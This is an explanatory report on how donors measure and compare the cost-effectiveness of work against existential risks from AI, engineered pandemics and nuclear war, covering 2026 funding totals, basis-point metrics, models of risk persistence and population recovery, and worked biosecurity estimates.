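# Comparing the cost-effectiveness of ways to reduce existential risk, and finding arbitrage between them

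## Existential risks, the work against them, and who pays for it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Donors who worry about such risks spend the most on advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026, foundations and wealthy individuals will spend more than $1.5 billion on reducing these three risks. They have to divide that money among interventions (any fundable activities meant to reduce existential risk) as different as a mathematics institute, a stock of respirators and a campaign for a new law. Comparing the cost-effectiveness of interventions means estimating how much each one lowers the probability of catastrophe for a given sum.

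Where the answers differ, moving money from one use to another may lower the total risk at no extra cost. Such a difference is called an arbitrage opportunity, by analogy with traders who profit from a price difference between two markets.

### What counts as an existential risk

Most of the literature starts from a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life early or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for desirable development. Bostrom had reached the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002) by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. Death or a life sentence is terminal for one person, genocide for one people, and an existential catastrophe for everyone. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would not be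 an existential catastrophe if civilisation later recovered, but a permanent worldwide tyranny could be one even if humanity survived.

"Drastic" is open to interpretation. A researcher who asked in 2021 how much donors should pay for a small cut in existential risk used a numerical threshold, counting any catastrophe that would permanently hold the value of Earth-originating intelligent life below 50% of what it could otherwise attain. On that scale, extinction is 0% and the worst imaginable futures, full of suffering, are −100%. The threshold is simple but blunt, since a future stuck at 45% of its possible value counts the same as extinction, while one stuck at 55% doesn't count.

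Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) surveys the choices behind such definitions. One can judge an event by its actual consequences or by the prospects it leaves at the time. Judging by prospects requires deciding whether the loss that matters is of expected value or of potential, and whose probabilities to use. Suppose a collapse leaves a few million farmers with even odds of ever rebuilding an industrial civilisation. Their potential is intact, since they could still rebuild, but about half of the future's expected value is gone.

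The definition of existential risk can affect which work a donor favors. Work that keeps people fed after a global disaster may do more to prevent collapse than extinction, so it looks better under a definition based on expected value than under one based on potential. Two analysts can also both report percentage points of existential risk but count different events.

### The main kinds of work

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, and on containing them when they do not. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, list robustness, security and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) among its subjects. People in AI policy and advocacy seek rules for AI developers, such as independent audits and export controls. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's larger donors, also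 favours liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Biosecurity work aims to prevent pandemics, especially engineered ones, or to stop them early. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of existential-risk work. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) sets out four lines of defence: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that limit airborne infection, detection systems that can pick up previously unknown pathogens, and fast development of medical countermeasures.

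Nuclear risk work focuses on war among the United States, Russia and China. The grants described in Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* fund policy research, training for future officials, and unofficial talks that keep these countries in contact when official communication is limited.

Researchers who work on food and industrial resilience assume that prevention may fail. They look for ways to feed people if smoke from a nuclear war or ash from a volcano dims the sun, or if electricity and industry break down across whole continents.

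Field-building supplies the people for all of this work. Coefficient's standard example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

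### Basis points, averages and margins

Donors can hope to reduce existential risk only slightly, so they measure reductions in basis points. A basis point (bp) is 0.01 percentage points of absolute probability, such as a fall in risk from 10.00% to 9.99%. Because the unit is absolute, cutting a 10% risk by a tenth counts as 100 basis points, while cutting a 0.1% risk by a tenth counts as one.

Cost-effectiveness is the reduction in risk divided by the cost. For example, a hypothetical programme that costs $200 million and lowers existential risk by two basis points reduces risk by 10 basis points per billion dollars. Donors often quote the inverse, which here is $100 million per basis point.

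A new donor needs to know a programme's marginal cost-effectiveness, meaning how much each additional dollar would reduce risk, and the programme's average is a poor guide to this. Suppose a programme has spent $100 million and lowered risk by 3 bp, an average of 30 bp per billion dollars. It started with its best ideas and people, so another $50 million would lower risk by only 0.25 bp, or 5 bp per billion. Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns by moving money to whichever fund would do more good with the next dollar, until the difference disappears. Its chief executive says that many of its best grants were far more cost-effective than its marginal ones, because staff had to recruit a founder or in effect build the organisation before there was anything to fund.

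A donation's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a donor gives $10 million to a laboratory that reduces risk by 10 bp per $1 billion, the gift appears to reduce risk by 0.1 bp. But if a foundation would otherwise have given the laboratory $8 million, the laboratory ends up only $2 million better off. The donor's total effect is then 0.02 bp through the laboratory, plus whatever the foundation achieves with the $8 million it kept.

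### Who pays

An informal estimate from mid-2026 puts the year's giving to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion, including about $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving. The funders' own statements support the total better than they support Coefficient Giving's share.

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August alone. As late as March, its chief executive had warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026. Some of these commitments run for several years, such as more than $70 million over two years for the research laboratory Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Part of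 the 2026 total will therefore reach researchers in later years. Coefficient's list of fields also does not mention AI policy, which may explain some of the gap to $1.2 billion.

For the other funders, Manifund, itself a platform for charitable grants, gives these expected totals for AI safety in 2026.

| Funder | Expected 2026 giving | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
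| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | A target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | A ceiling ("up to") for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | A plan; over $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Published recommendations |
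| Seven smaller funders | $138 million | Mixed |

The column adds up to about $1.85 billion, but several entries are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI developer OpenAI, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. As of 1 November it had published no list of recipients, and its programme also covers cyber-defence, biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. Longview directed over $75 million in 2025 across all its causes and now promises only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger". Entering $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $75 million for Longview and $60 million for Astralis lowers the total to about $1.57 billion. That total still includes some double counting, since several of these funds pass on one another's money.

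So $1.6 billion is a reasonable round figure. At the low end of its forecast, Coefficient's share looks closer to two-thirds than to three-quarters. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The couple probably provides about half of all giving to AI safety.

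Biosecurity receives much less. Coefficient Giving put $30 million into it in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. Other donors also contribute, so the field's total funding is higher.

Nuclear risk gets even less philanthropic funding, about $45 million a year worldwide according to Longview Philanthropy, and less than half of that goes to the work most relevant to catastrophe. The main reason is that the MacArthur Foundation, once the largest funder, left the field. It invested $100 million between 2015 and 2020 and closed its programme with a final $30 million for 2021 to 2023, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. In 2025 five funders started a joint fund with up to $10.2 million (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). Its first round drew nearly 500 applications, including more than $68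 million in promising proposals, and awarded $5.4 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, has given about $180 million since 1983, while Coefficient committed nearly twice that to AI in a single month.

Governments also pay to reduce nuclear risk. The US federal budget for civilian nuclear risk reduction (arms control, safeguards and threat reduction) is about $2.3 billion a year, about fifty times what donors give worldwide. Longview argues that private grants buy things the public budget cannot. Whether nuclear risk reduction is short of money depends on whether that is true.

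Some donors spread their money over several risks. Members and partners of Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gave $10.8 million to its programme on global catastrophic risks in 2025. All these totals could soon look small. The founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised to give away shares worth $112 billion at its stock-market debut price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

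### Why the comparison is hard

Coefficient estimates that its grants to global health have saved over 100,000 lives. Claims like that are based on trials in which researchers compared people who received a treatment with people who did not. Researchers cannot run such trials for existential risk, because the outcome is a single event that nobody can observe in advance or repeat.

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. At an illustrative 10 basis points per billion dollars, the grant should lower existential risk by 1.6 basis points, say from 10.000% to 9.984%. Whether a catastrophe happens will reveal very little about the grant's effect, since avoiding one was likely anyway, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to evaluate the grant.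 Detecting a difference of that size by the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power) would require rerunning history about 55 million times with the grant and as many without it.

Betting markets are no help because, as Bostrom pointed out in *Existential Risks*, a wager on human extinction would never pay out, whichever way it went. Similarly, Campos and Schiff write that some of the feared harms from AI lie entirely in the future, so the people working against them get little useful feedback on which strategies succeed.

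Donors can observe only the steps that come before a reduction in risk. They can count the MATS alumni who took safety jobs. They can also see that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed the Pugwash Conferences, philanthropically funded meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War, which Longview credits with helping to shape the treaty. But they cannot observe whether the treaty prevented a war, so every estimate of risk reduction relies on judgement about how much such steps lowered the risk.

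The next sections cover how analysts measure and model risk reduction per dollar, how they compare work on different risks, and how cheap the reduction must be before a donor should pay for it. Later sections cover what an additional dollar changes, then arbitrage between interventions, between funders, and between giving now and giving later.

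## Measuring risk reduction per dollar

The usual measure of an intervention's cost-effectiveness has three terms:

value per dollar = (fall in the probability of catastrophe × value at stake) ÷ cost

The value at stake is how much better the future would be if humanity escaped the catastrophe than if it did not. People disagree enormously about how large this is. Some donors count only the eight billion people alive today. A case Bostrom calls conservative, in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, gives about 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million times as many.

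Donors can often rank ways of reducing existential risk without agreeing on how much the future is worth. Suppose programme A costs $50 million and lowers the risk by 1 basis point, while programme B costs $200 million and lowers it by 2. Counting eight billion lives, A saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $62.50 each, and B saves 1.6 million, at $125 each. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, both programmes cost a tiny fraction of a cent per life, but A's cost is still half of B's. The number of lives multiplies both benefits equally, so donors can leave it out and compare the risk reduction per billion dollars, which is 20 basis points for A and 10 for B. They need to value the future only when comparing this work with other causes, such as global health.

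The cancellation works only if both programmes protect the same future. It can fail if one programme's effects last longer, if one changes how good the future will be, or if they prevent catastrophes of different severity.

### Relative and absolute reductions

A "20% reduction in risk" can be relative or absolute, as the philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). A relative reduction of 20% lowers a 10% risk to 8%, while an absolute reduction of 20 percentage points lowers a 30% risk to 10%.

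Basis points measure absolute reductions, so halving a 0.01% risk reduces it by 0.5 bp, while removing one hundredth of a 10% risk reduces it by 10 bp. If each programme costs $50 million, the first achieves 10 bp per billion dollars and the second 200.

To convert a relative risk reduction into basis points (bp), an analyst multiplies it by the starting risk, estimates of which can differ widely. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed in 2017 that $250 billion of biosecurity spending would remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe that ends humanity. Their estimates of that risk ranged from 0.00016% to 2% per century. At the highest estimate, the programme would reduce the risk by 2 bp per century, or 0.008 bp per billion dollars, which is 12,500 times the reduction at the lowest estimate. They put the cost at between about 12 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved. Two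 donors who agree on what fraction of each risk a programme removes can still rank biosecurity and AI safety in opposite orders if they disagree about the starting risks.

### Several risks at once

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks this century, with probabilities r₁ and r₂. It survives both with probability (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). Lowering r₁ by d raises that probability by d(1 − r₂), which is slightly less than d because the second catastrophe might happen anyway.

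If the risk from AI is 10% and the risk from pandemics is 2% (both figures are illustrative), cutting the AI risk by 10 bp raises the chance of survival by 9.8 bp, while cutting the pandemic risk by 10 bp raises it by 9 bp. That difference is too small to matter when the estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten. But for someone who puts the AI risk at 90%, a 10 bp cut in pandemic risk raises the chance of survival by only 1 bp, because most of the worlds that escape the pandemic are lost to AI.

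Large reductions also reinforce one another. If two risks are each 50%, the chance of survival is 25%. Eliminating one raises that chance to 50%, and eliminating the other as well raises it to 100%, so the second step is worth twice as much as the first. This effect is negligible at the scale of private giving. Two cuts of 10 bp each produce only 0.01 bp more than the sum of their separate effects, so donors can add up small reductions.

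The risks may not be independent of each other. A war between great powers could make a reckless AI race and the use of engineered pathogens more likely. An analyst who credits a peace programme only with lowering the risk of nuclear war would then rank it too low.

### How long a reduction lasts

Lowering risk this century does not lower it for all time. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (0.0001 bp) would be worth at least 100 million lives, multiplying 10¹⁶ future lives by 1 in 100 million. Thorstad objects that this multiplication works only if the reduction is in the total risk over the billion years in which those lives would be lived.

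To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity must get through ten million centuries. If the risk per century is a constant r, this requires

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 1/100,000,000

Taking natural logarithms gives r ≈ 18.4 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 1.8 in a million per century. Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, which is a little stricter than necessary, since the chance of survival would then be about 11 in 100 million. Both figures are roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20% that many people in the field estimate for this century, so even this tiny reduction in total risk requires a huge reduction in the risk per century.

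Even a small annual risk compounds over time if it stays constant. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, at that rate, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

Thorstad develops the point in *High risk, low reward*, using a model that goes back to the philosopher Toby Ord and to Thomas Adamczewski. Each century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same extinction risk, r. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again, so the value of the future, W, satisfies

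W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Surviving this century is worth v + W, which equals v/r, so an absolute reduction of d in this century's risk is worth d × v/r. A relative reduction of f lowers the risk by f × r, so it is worth f × v whatever the starting risk. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth only one century.

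Thorstad concludes that people who think existential risk is high have less reason to think reducing it is astronomically valuable. Assuming that later centuries will be more valuable raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, but 49,950 times as much when it is 0.2%.

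None of this changes the ranking of interventions that act only on this century's risk, because v/r multiplies their values equally, but it does change how they rank against work with lasting effects. In the same model, a small relative reduction in risk that persists through every future century is worth about 1/r times as much as one that lasts a single century, or 5 times as much at a 20% risk and 100 times at a 1% risk.

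Thorstad's reworking of the biosecurity estimates above gives the same ratios. With one of the three sets of starting risks, and a total existential risk of 20% per century, the programme costs $7,100 to $20,000 per year of life if its effect lasts forever and $35,000 to $100,000 if it lasts one century. With a total risk of 1%, it costs $18 to $50 if the effect lasts forever and $1,800 to $5,000 if it lasts one century. Donors should therefore pay more for lasting effects if they think the total risk is low.

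Most interventions will not last even a century. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report by Muñoz Morán for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, therefore models risk by year instead of by century, and lets the analyst choose any path for the risk over time. Its examples range from a law restricting computing power for AI, which a new government might repeal after five years, to an asteroid shield that works for thousands of years. The report uses an annual risk of 0.2229%, which adds up to about 20% over a century. From that baseline, one can calculate that halving the annual risk for five years reduces the risk over the century by about 45 basis points, while lowering it by a tenth for fifty years reduces it by about 90. A donor who compared only the first-year effects would choose the programme that reduces risk less over the century.

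#### A limited period of danger

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk may be high only for a limited period, called the time of perils. The astronomer Carl Sagan and, later, Ord suggested that humanity gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power. If humanity survives the next century, or the next few, it may be safe for a very long time.

Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, at risk r in each, and that the safe future afterwards is worth S. Thorstad calculates that a relative reduction of f in this century's risk is then worth

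f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part is always less than one century's value. The second part is the value of the safe future multiplied by the chance that the reduction saves humanity this century and humanity then survives the remaining dangerous centuries. This second part can be very large, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. For a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk, with a risk of 20% in each dangerous century, Thorstad obtains the following values, measured in centuries like the present one.

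| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. The destructive technologies that make people pessimistic about this century will presumably keep improving. Sagan and Ord expect humanity to grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks their argument lacks detail. For example, uniting all nations would give a country with 5% of the world's people only about twenty times its present incentive to prevent extinction. For China and India, which each have over 15%, it would be less than seven times.

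Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As societies in that model grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they shift labour and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas most of the feared catastrophes come from technology. It also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, although each country would rather leave that expense to others.

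These are good reasons to doubt that the danger will pass soon, but a donor doesn't need to be confident that it will. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% forever, should value the reduction at about 16 centuries, compared with 0.1 centuries under constant risk. Thorstad's original conclusion would hold only if that 10% were instead below one in a thousand. He also sets aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks, though this may be the most important version of the argument for donors to AI safety.

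A limited period of danger favours work that acts quickly. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. A 10% relative reduction is worth about 16 centuries if it takes effect in either dangerous century, but only 0.06 if it takes effect in the third. Under a constant 20% risk, delaying the reduction from the first century to the third would reduce its value by only about a third. A donor who expects the danger to be limited in this way should rank a fast-acting safeguard far above an institution that needs two hundred years to mature, even if both remove the same fraction of the risk they face.

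### How good the surviving future is

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against making this the only goal, because some actions also affect how good the future will be if humanity avoids one.

They split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With P₀ and K₀ for the values without the action and P₁ and K₁ for the values with it, the gain is

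(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Basis points of existential risk measure only the change in risk, not the change in how valuable the future would be if civilisation survives. In the paper's main example, small terrorist groups can build weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. It would do more harm than good, because risk would fall by 100 bp while the loss of value would be equivalent to a 500 bp increase in risk. Under Maxipok, it would still be the better choice. The two effects would balance if the future lost only 1% of its value.

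One can ignore the second part if nearly all possible futures are either excellent or close to worthless, an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Bostrom defended a similar view, suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care.

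Another defence is that value has a ceiling, so most decent futures come close to it. But suffering seems to have no corresponding floor, which would leave a wide range of bad futures. A third defence is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about that, but they point out that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. The total value would then depend on how much each group controls and could fall anywhere between the extremes. A reader of the forum version of *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary of the paper, objected that if there were a vast number of groups, the average would be very hard to influence, and survival would again be the main issue.

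Changes in quality must also last to matter much over the whole future. MacAskill and Assadi think this century is at least as likely to fix some values or institutions permanently as to end in extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking the copies against the original. Settlers could hold distant star systems against much stronger attackers, which would make the first division of space permanent. MacAskill and Assadi therefore recommend work such as adding renewal clauses to major treaties and delaying claims on resources in space.

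Other forum readers defended Maxipok, which Bostrom himself called a rule of thumb, as a practical guide. One argued that most of the bad arrangements that could become permanent would destroy over 90% of the future's value. Those already count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them already counts as basis points of risk reduction. The same reader noted that the paper shows that better actions can exist, but not that donors who look for them would do better on average. Another observed that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent.

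These replies support Maxipok as a starting point, but they don't justify ignoring side effects when ranking campaigns. Suppose two campaigns each cost $100 million. One lowers existential risk by 3 bp by placing all advanced AI under a single agency, and the other lowers it by 1 bp through better security. Counting only risk reduction, the first achieves 30 bp per billion dollars and the second 10. But if the agency also makes the surviving future 0.05% worse, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, the expected loss is equivalent to 4.5 bp of added risk, so the first campaign does net harm. Basis points per dollar still works as a measure for stockpiling respirators, which hardly affects how the future is governed. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, adds that reducing existential risk is no less valuable in absolute terms than before.

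### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Survivors can rebuild, but extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) question whether the population would recover.

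One measure of a catastrophe is the share of all present and future lives lost divided by the share of present lives lost. For extinction, this ratio is 1. For a catastrophe that kills half the world, it is also 1 if the population stays halved forever, but close to 0 if the population soon recovers and humanity lasts a long time.

Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments care mainly about people alive today and spend on each risk until an extra dollar would benefit those people equally whichever risk it went to. If so, the ratio also measures relative cost-effectiveness. Governments would do less to prevent a catastrophe that kills half the population than one that kills everyone, so cheaper ways to prevent the smaller catastrophe would remain. An extra dollar would lower its probability by twice as much. If the smaller catastrophe also does half the permanent damage, preventing either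 one is equally cost-effective.

Whether the population recovers from a catastrophe depends on how survivors decide how many children to have. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models of this decision. If social norms determine family size, a halved population stays halved. In Thomas Malthus's model, survivors are richer because they each have more land and other resources, so they have larger families until the population recovers. In the Barro–Becker model, the standard economic account of modern fertility, survivors also earn higher wages, which makes time spent raising children more expensive. With typical parameters, the population partly recovers if the catastrophe kills less than 13%, but above that the permanent decline is larger than the initial one. The permanent decline is largest relative to the initial one when a catastrophe kills about 35%.

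If a war destroyed half of the world's capital and half of its people, wages and wealth per person would stay about the same. Survivors would therefore have no economic reason to change the size of their families, and the population would stay at half its former size.

Alexandrie and Eden present this as a possibility rather than a forecast. In one illustrative calculation, saving lives with bed nets, combined with investment, is about 1,000 times as cost-effective as biosecurity was in an earlier estimate, but the calculation assumes that today's fertility patterns last indefinitely. Malthusian growth could return if families with a strong desire for children gradually became the majority, or if machines multiplied until they ran short of energy or land. The comparison also depends on their assumption about governments, because preventing extinction regains its advantage if governments neglect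 it more than smaller disasters.

When the catastrophes differ in severity, the size of the future no longer cancels out of the comparison. Thorstad cites a demographic projection in which only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. If 30 billion are still to come, extinction would mean the loss of 38 billion present and future lives. A catastrophe that killed four billion people but left later births unchanged would lose about a tenth as many. If 10¹⁶ lives are still to come, that catastrophe's toll would be a negligible fraction of the loss from extinction.

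Suppose a billion dollars spent on a food-resilience programme lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills half of humanity by 40 basis points (bp), while a billion spent on an AI safety programme lowers the risk of extinction by 10 bp. If the population would never recover from the catastrophe, the food programme is worth as much as a 20 bp reduction in extinction risk, so it ranks first. If the catastrophe would not affect later births, the food programme is worth about 4 bp if 30 billion people are still to be born and almost nothing if 10¹⁶ are, so the AI programme ranks first.

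## Estimating what one intervention achieves

A trial of a fellowship for AI safety researchers can measure the fellowship's effect on the fellows' careers but not on the risk of extinction, so somebody has to estimate how much the career changes affect that risk.

### What trials can reach

In Nuno Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), the closest things to a trial are studies of such intermediate results. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could pick some of them by lottery and follow everyone for a few years. It could also compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, which is a natural experiment because circumstances, not researchers, create the comparison. Few organisations working on existential risk have randomised anything.

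Suppose 80% of the fellows end up in safety jobs, against 60% of the comparison group. A study would need about 80 people in each group to detect this difference by the usual statistical standards, and two or three cohorts could supply them. Lobbying is harder to study this way because there are few campaigns for safety laws to compare, even across countries and years, and they differ in too many ways.

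Trials can also count the same result more than once. Suppose a donor paid for a safety bill's campaign, a think tank drafted the text and an adviser persuaded a minister, and the bill would have failed if any one of them had been missing. Each can claim the bill's full effect, so if it lowers risk by 1 bp, their claims add up to 3 bp. Economists avoid this with the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. Here it gives each a third of the credit. Nobody can calculate it for existential risk, since that would require knowing how history would have gone with every combination of participants. As a rough substitute, Sempere reduces an estimate according to how many participants the result depended on.

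Analysts therefore use models. A bottom-up model multiplies the size of a risk by the fraction of it that one intervention removes. A top-down model divides what a whole field has achieved by what the field has cost.

### Building the estimate from its parts

The usual bottom-up model has four factors:

risk reduction = baseline risk × share of it addressed × chance the work succeeds × size of the effect if it does

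Consider an illustrative $500 million network for detecting unknown pathogens. Suppose the risk from engineered pandemics is 1 in 30, or 333 bp, and half of that comes from pathogens that spread unnoticed at first. Suppose also that the network has a 20% chance of working as planned, and that a working network would remove a tenth of the risk it addresses. The expected reduction is 333 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 3.3 bp, which is 6.7 bp per billion dollars. Errors in the factors also multiply, so if each of the four is three times too high, the answer is 81 times too high.

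The biosecurity estimate from the previous section is a model of this kind. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cost a programme that would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards for a century. They use the formula

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

where C is the cost, $250 billion, and N is the expected number of extinction-level biological catastrophes in a century. L is the number of life-years lost if one happens. Ten billion people living for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶, and they use the round figure of 10¹⁶. R is the fraction of the risk that the programme removes, 1%, and it stands for the last three factors of the bottom-up model together.

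Model 1 takes N from an informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. At 2%, the programme saves 0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01, or 2 trillion life-years, at $0.125 each. At 0.05%, it saves 50 billion, at $5 each. The range of $0.125 to $5 therefore reflects two different risks rather than uncertainty about one. A programme that worked against both would cost slightly less than $0.125 per life-year.

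Model 2 starts from an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that an accident in a US laboratory working on dangerous pathogens has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiply by four because they assume that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. They also assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

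Model 3 extrapolates from past attacks and wars. Death tolls in both roughly follow a power law, so each tenfold rise in deaths makes an event rarer by a constant factor, which is about three for terrorism with chemical or biological weapons. If this pattern holds for much larger attacks, about one in 70,000 would kill five billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that a disaster of that size would lead to extinction, the risk is 0.00014% a year. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.00005%. These figures are the two ends of the model's range, but as before, they measure separate risks, so the total is their sum.

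| Basis for the risk | Risk per century | Cost per life-year | Risk reduction, bp per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: survey | 0.05% to 2% | $5 to $0.125 | 0.0002 to 0.008 |
| Model 2: laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $1,600 to $31 | 0.0000006 to 0.00003 |
| Model 3: past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $50 to $18 | 0.00002 to 0.00006 |

The last column is a conversion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard Models 2 and 3 as conservative, because a record of past accidents and attacks can't reflect technology that would give many more people access to advanced bioweapons. They also warn that all their estimates could be off by many orders of magnitude.

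The choice of model matters most to a government that cares mainly about people alive now or soon. With future benefits discounted at 5% a year, the cost per life-year is $1,300 to $52,000 under Model 1, below the $100,000 that rich countries commonly accept for healthcare. Under Model 2, it is $330,000 to $16 million.

The 1% is a judgment, adjusted from a World Bank estimate that the same upgrade would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie apply the 20% to ordinary biological attacks but cut it to 1% for existential risks, on the grounds that whoever designed a pathogen to kill everyone would also design it to defeat medicine. This reasoning is sensible, but it would support 0.1% or 3% equally well. Using 0.1% would make the cost per life-year ten times as high, and using 3% would cut it to a third.

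Even in the most favourable row, at 0.008 bp per billion dollars, reducing the risk by one basis point costs $125 billion. This figure is a poor guide to the biosecurity work donors fund, because a century of better clinics and veterinary services is a very broad way to prevent extinction and mostly brings other benefits. Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect that far cheaper ways exist, and point to the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, which had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. If $1 billion spent on strengthening the convention removed 0.1% of the 2% risk, the reduction would be 0.2 bp per billion dollars, 25 times the figure for the health systems.

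### Where the baseline figures come from

The best-known baseline figures come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports his estimates as 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. These are personal judgements, and Ord asks readers not to treat them as precise. He says they should only "show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*).

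Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to collect such judgements from 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years). From June to October 2022 they made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers, with prizes for persuading others. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. For any global catastrophe, including ones that humanity would survive, the medians were 20% and 9%.

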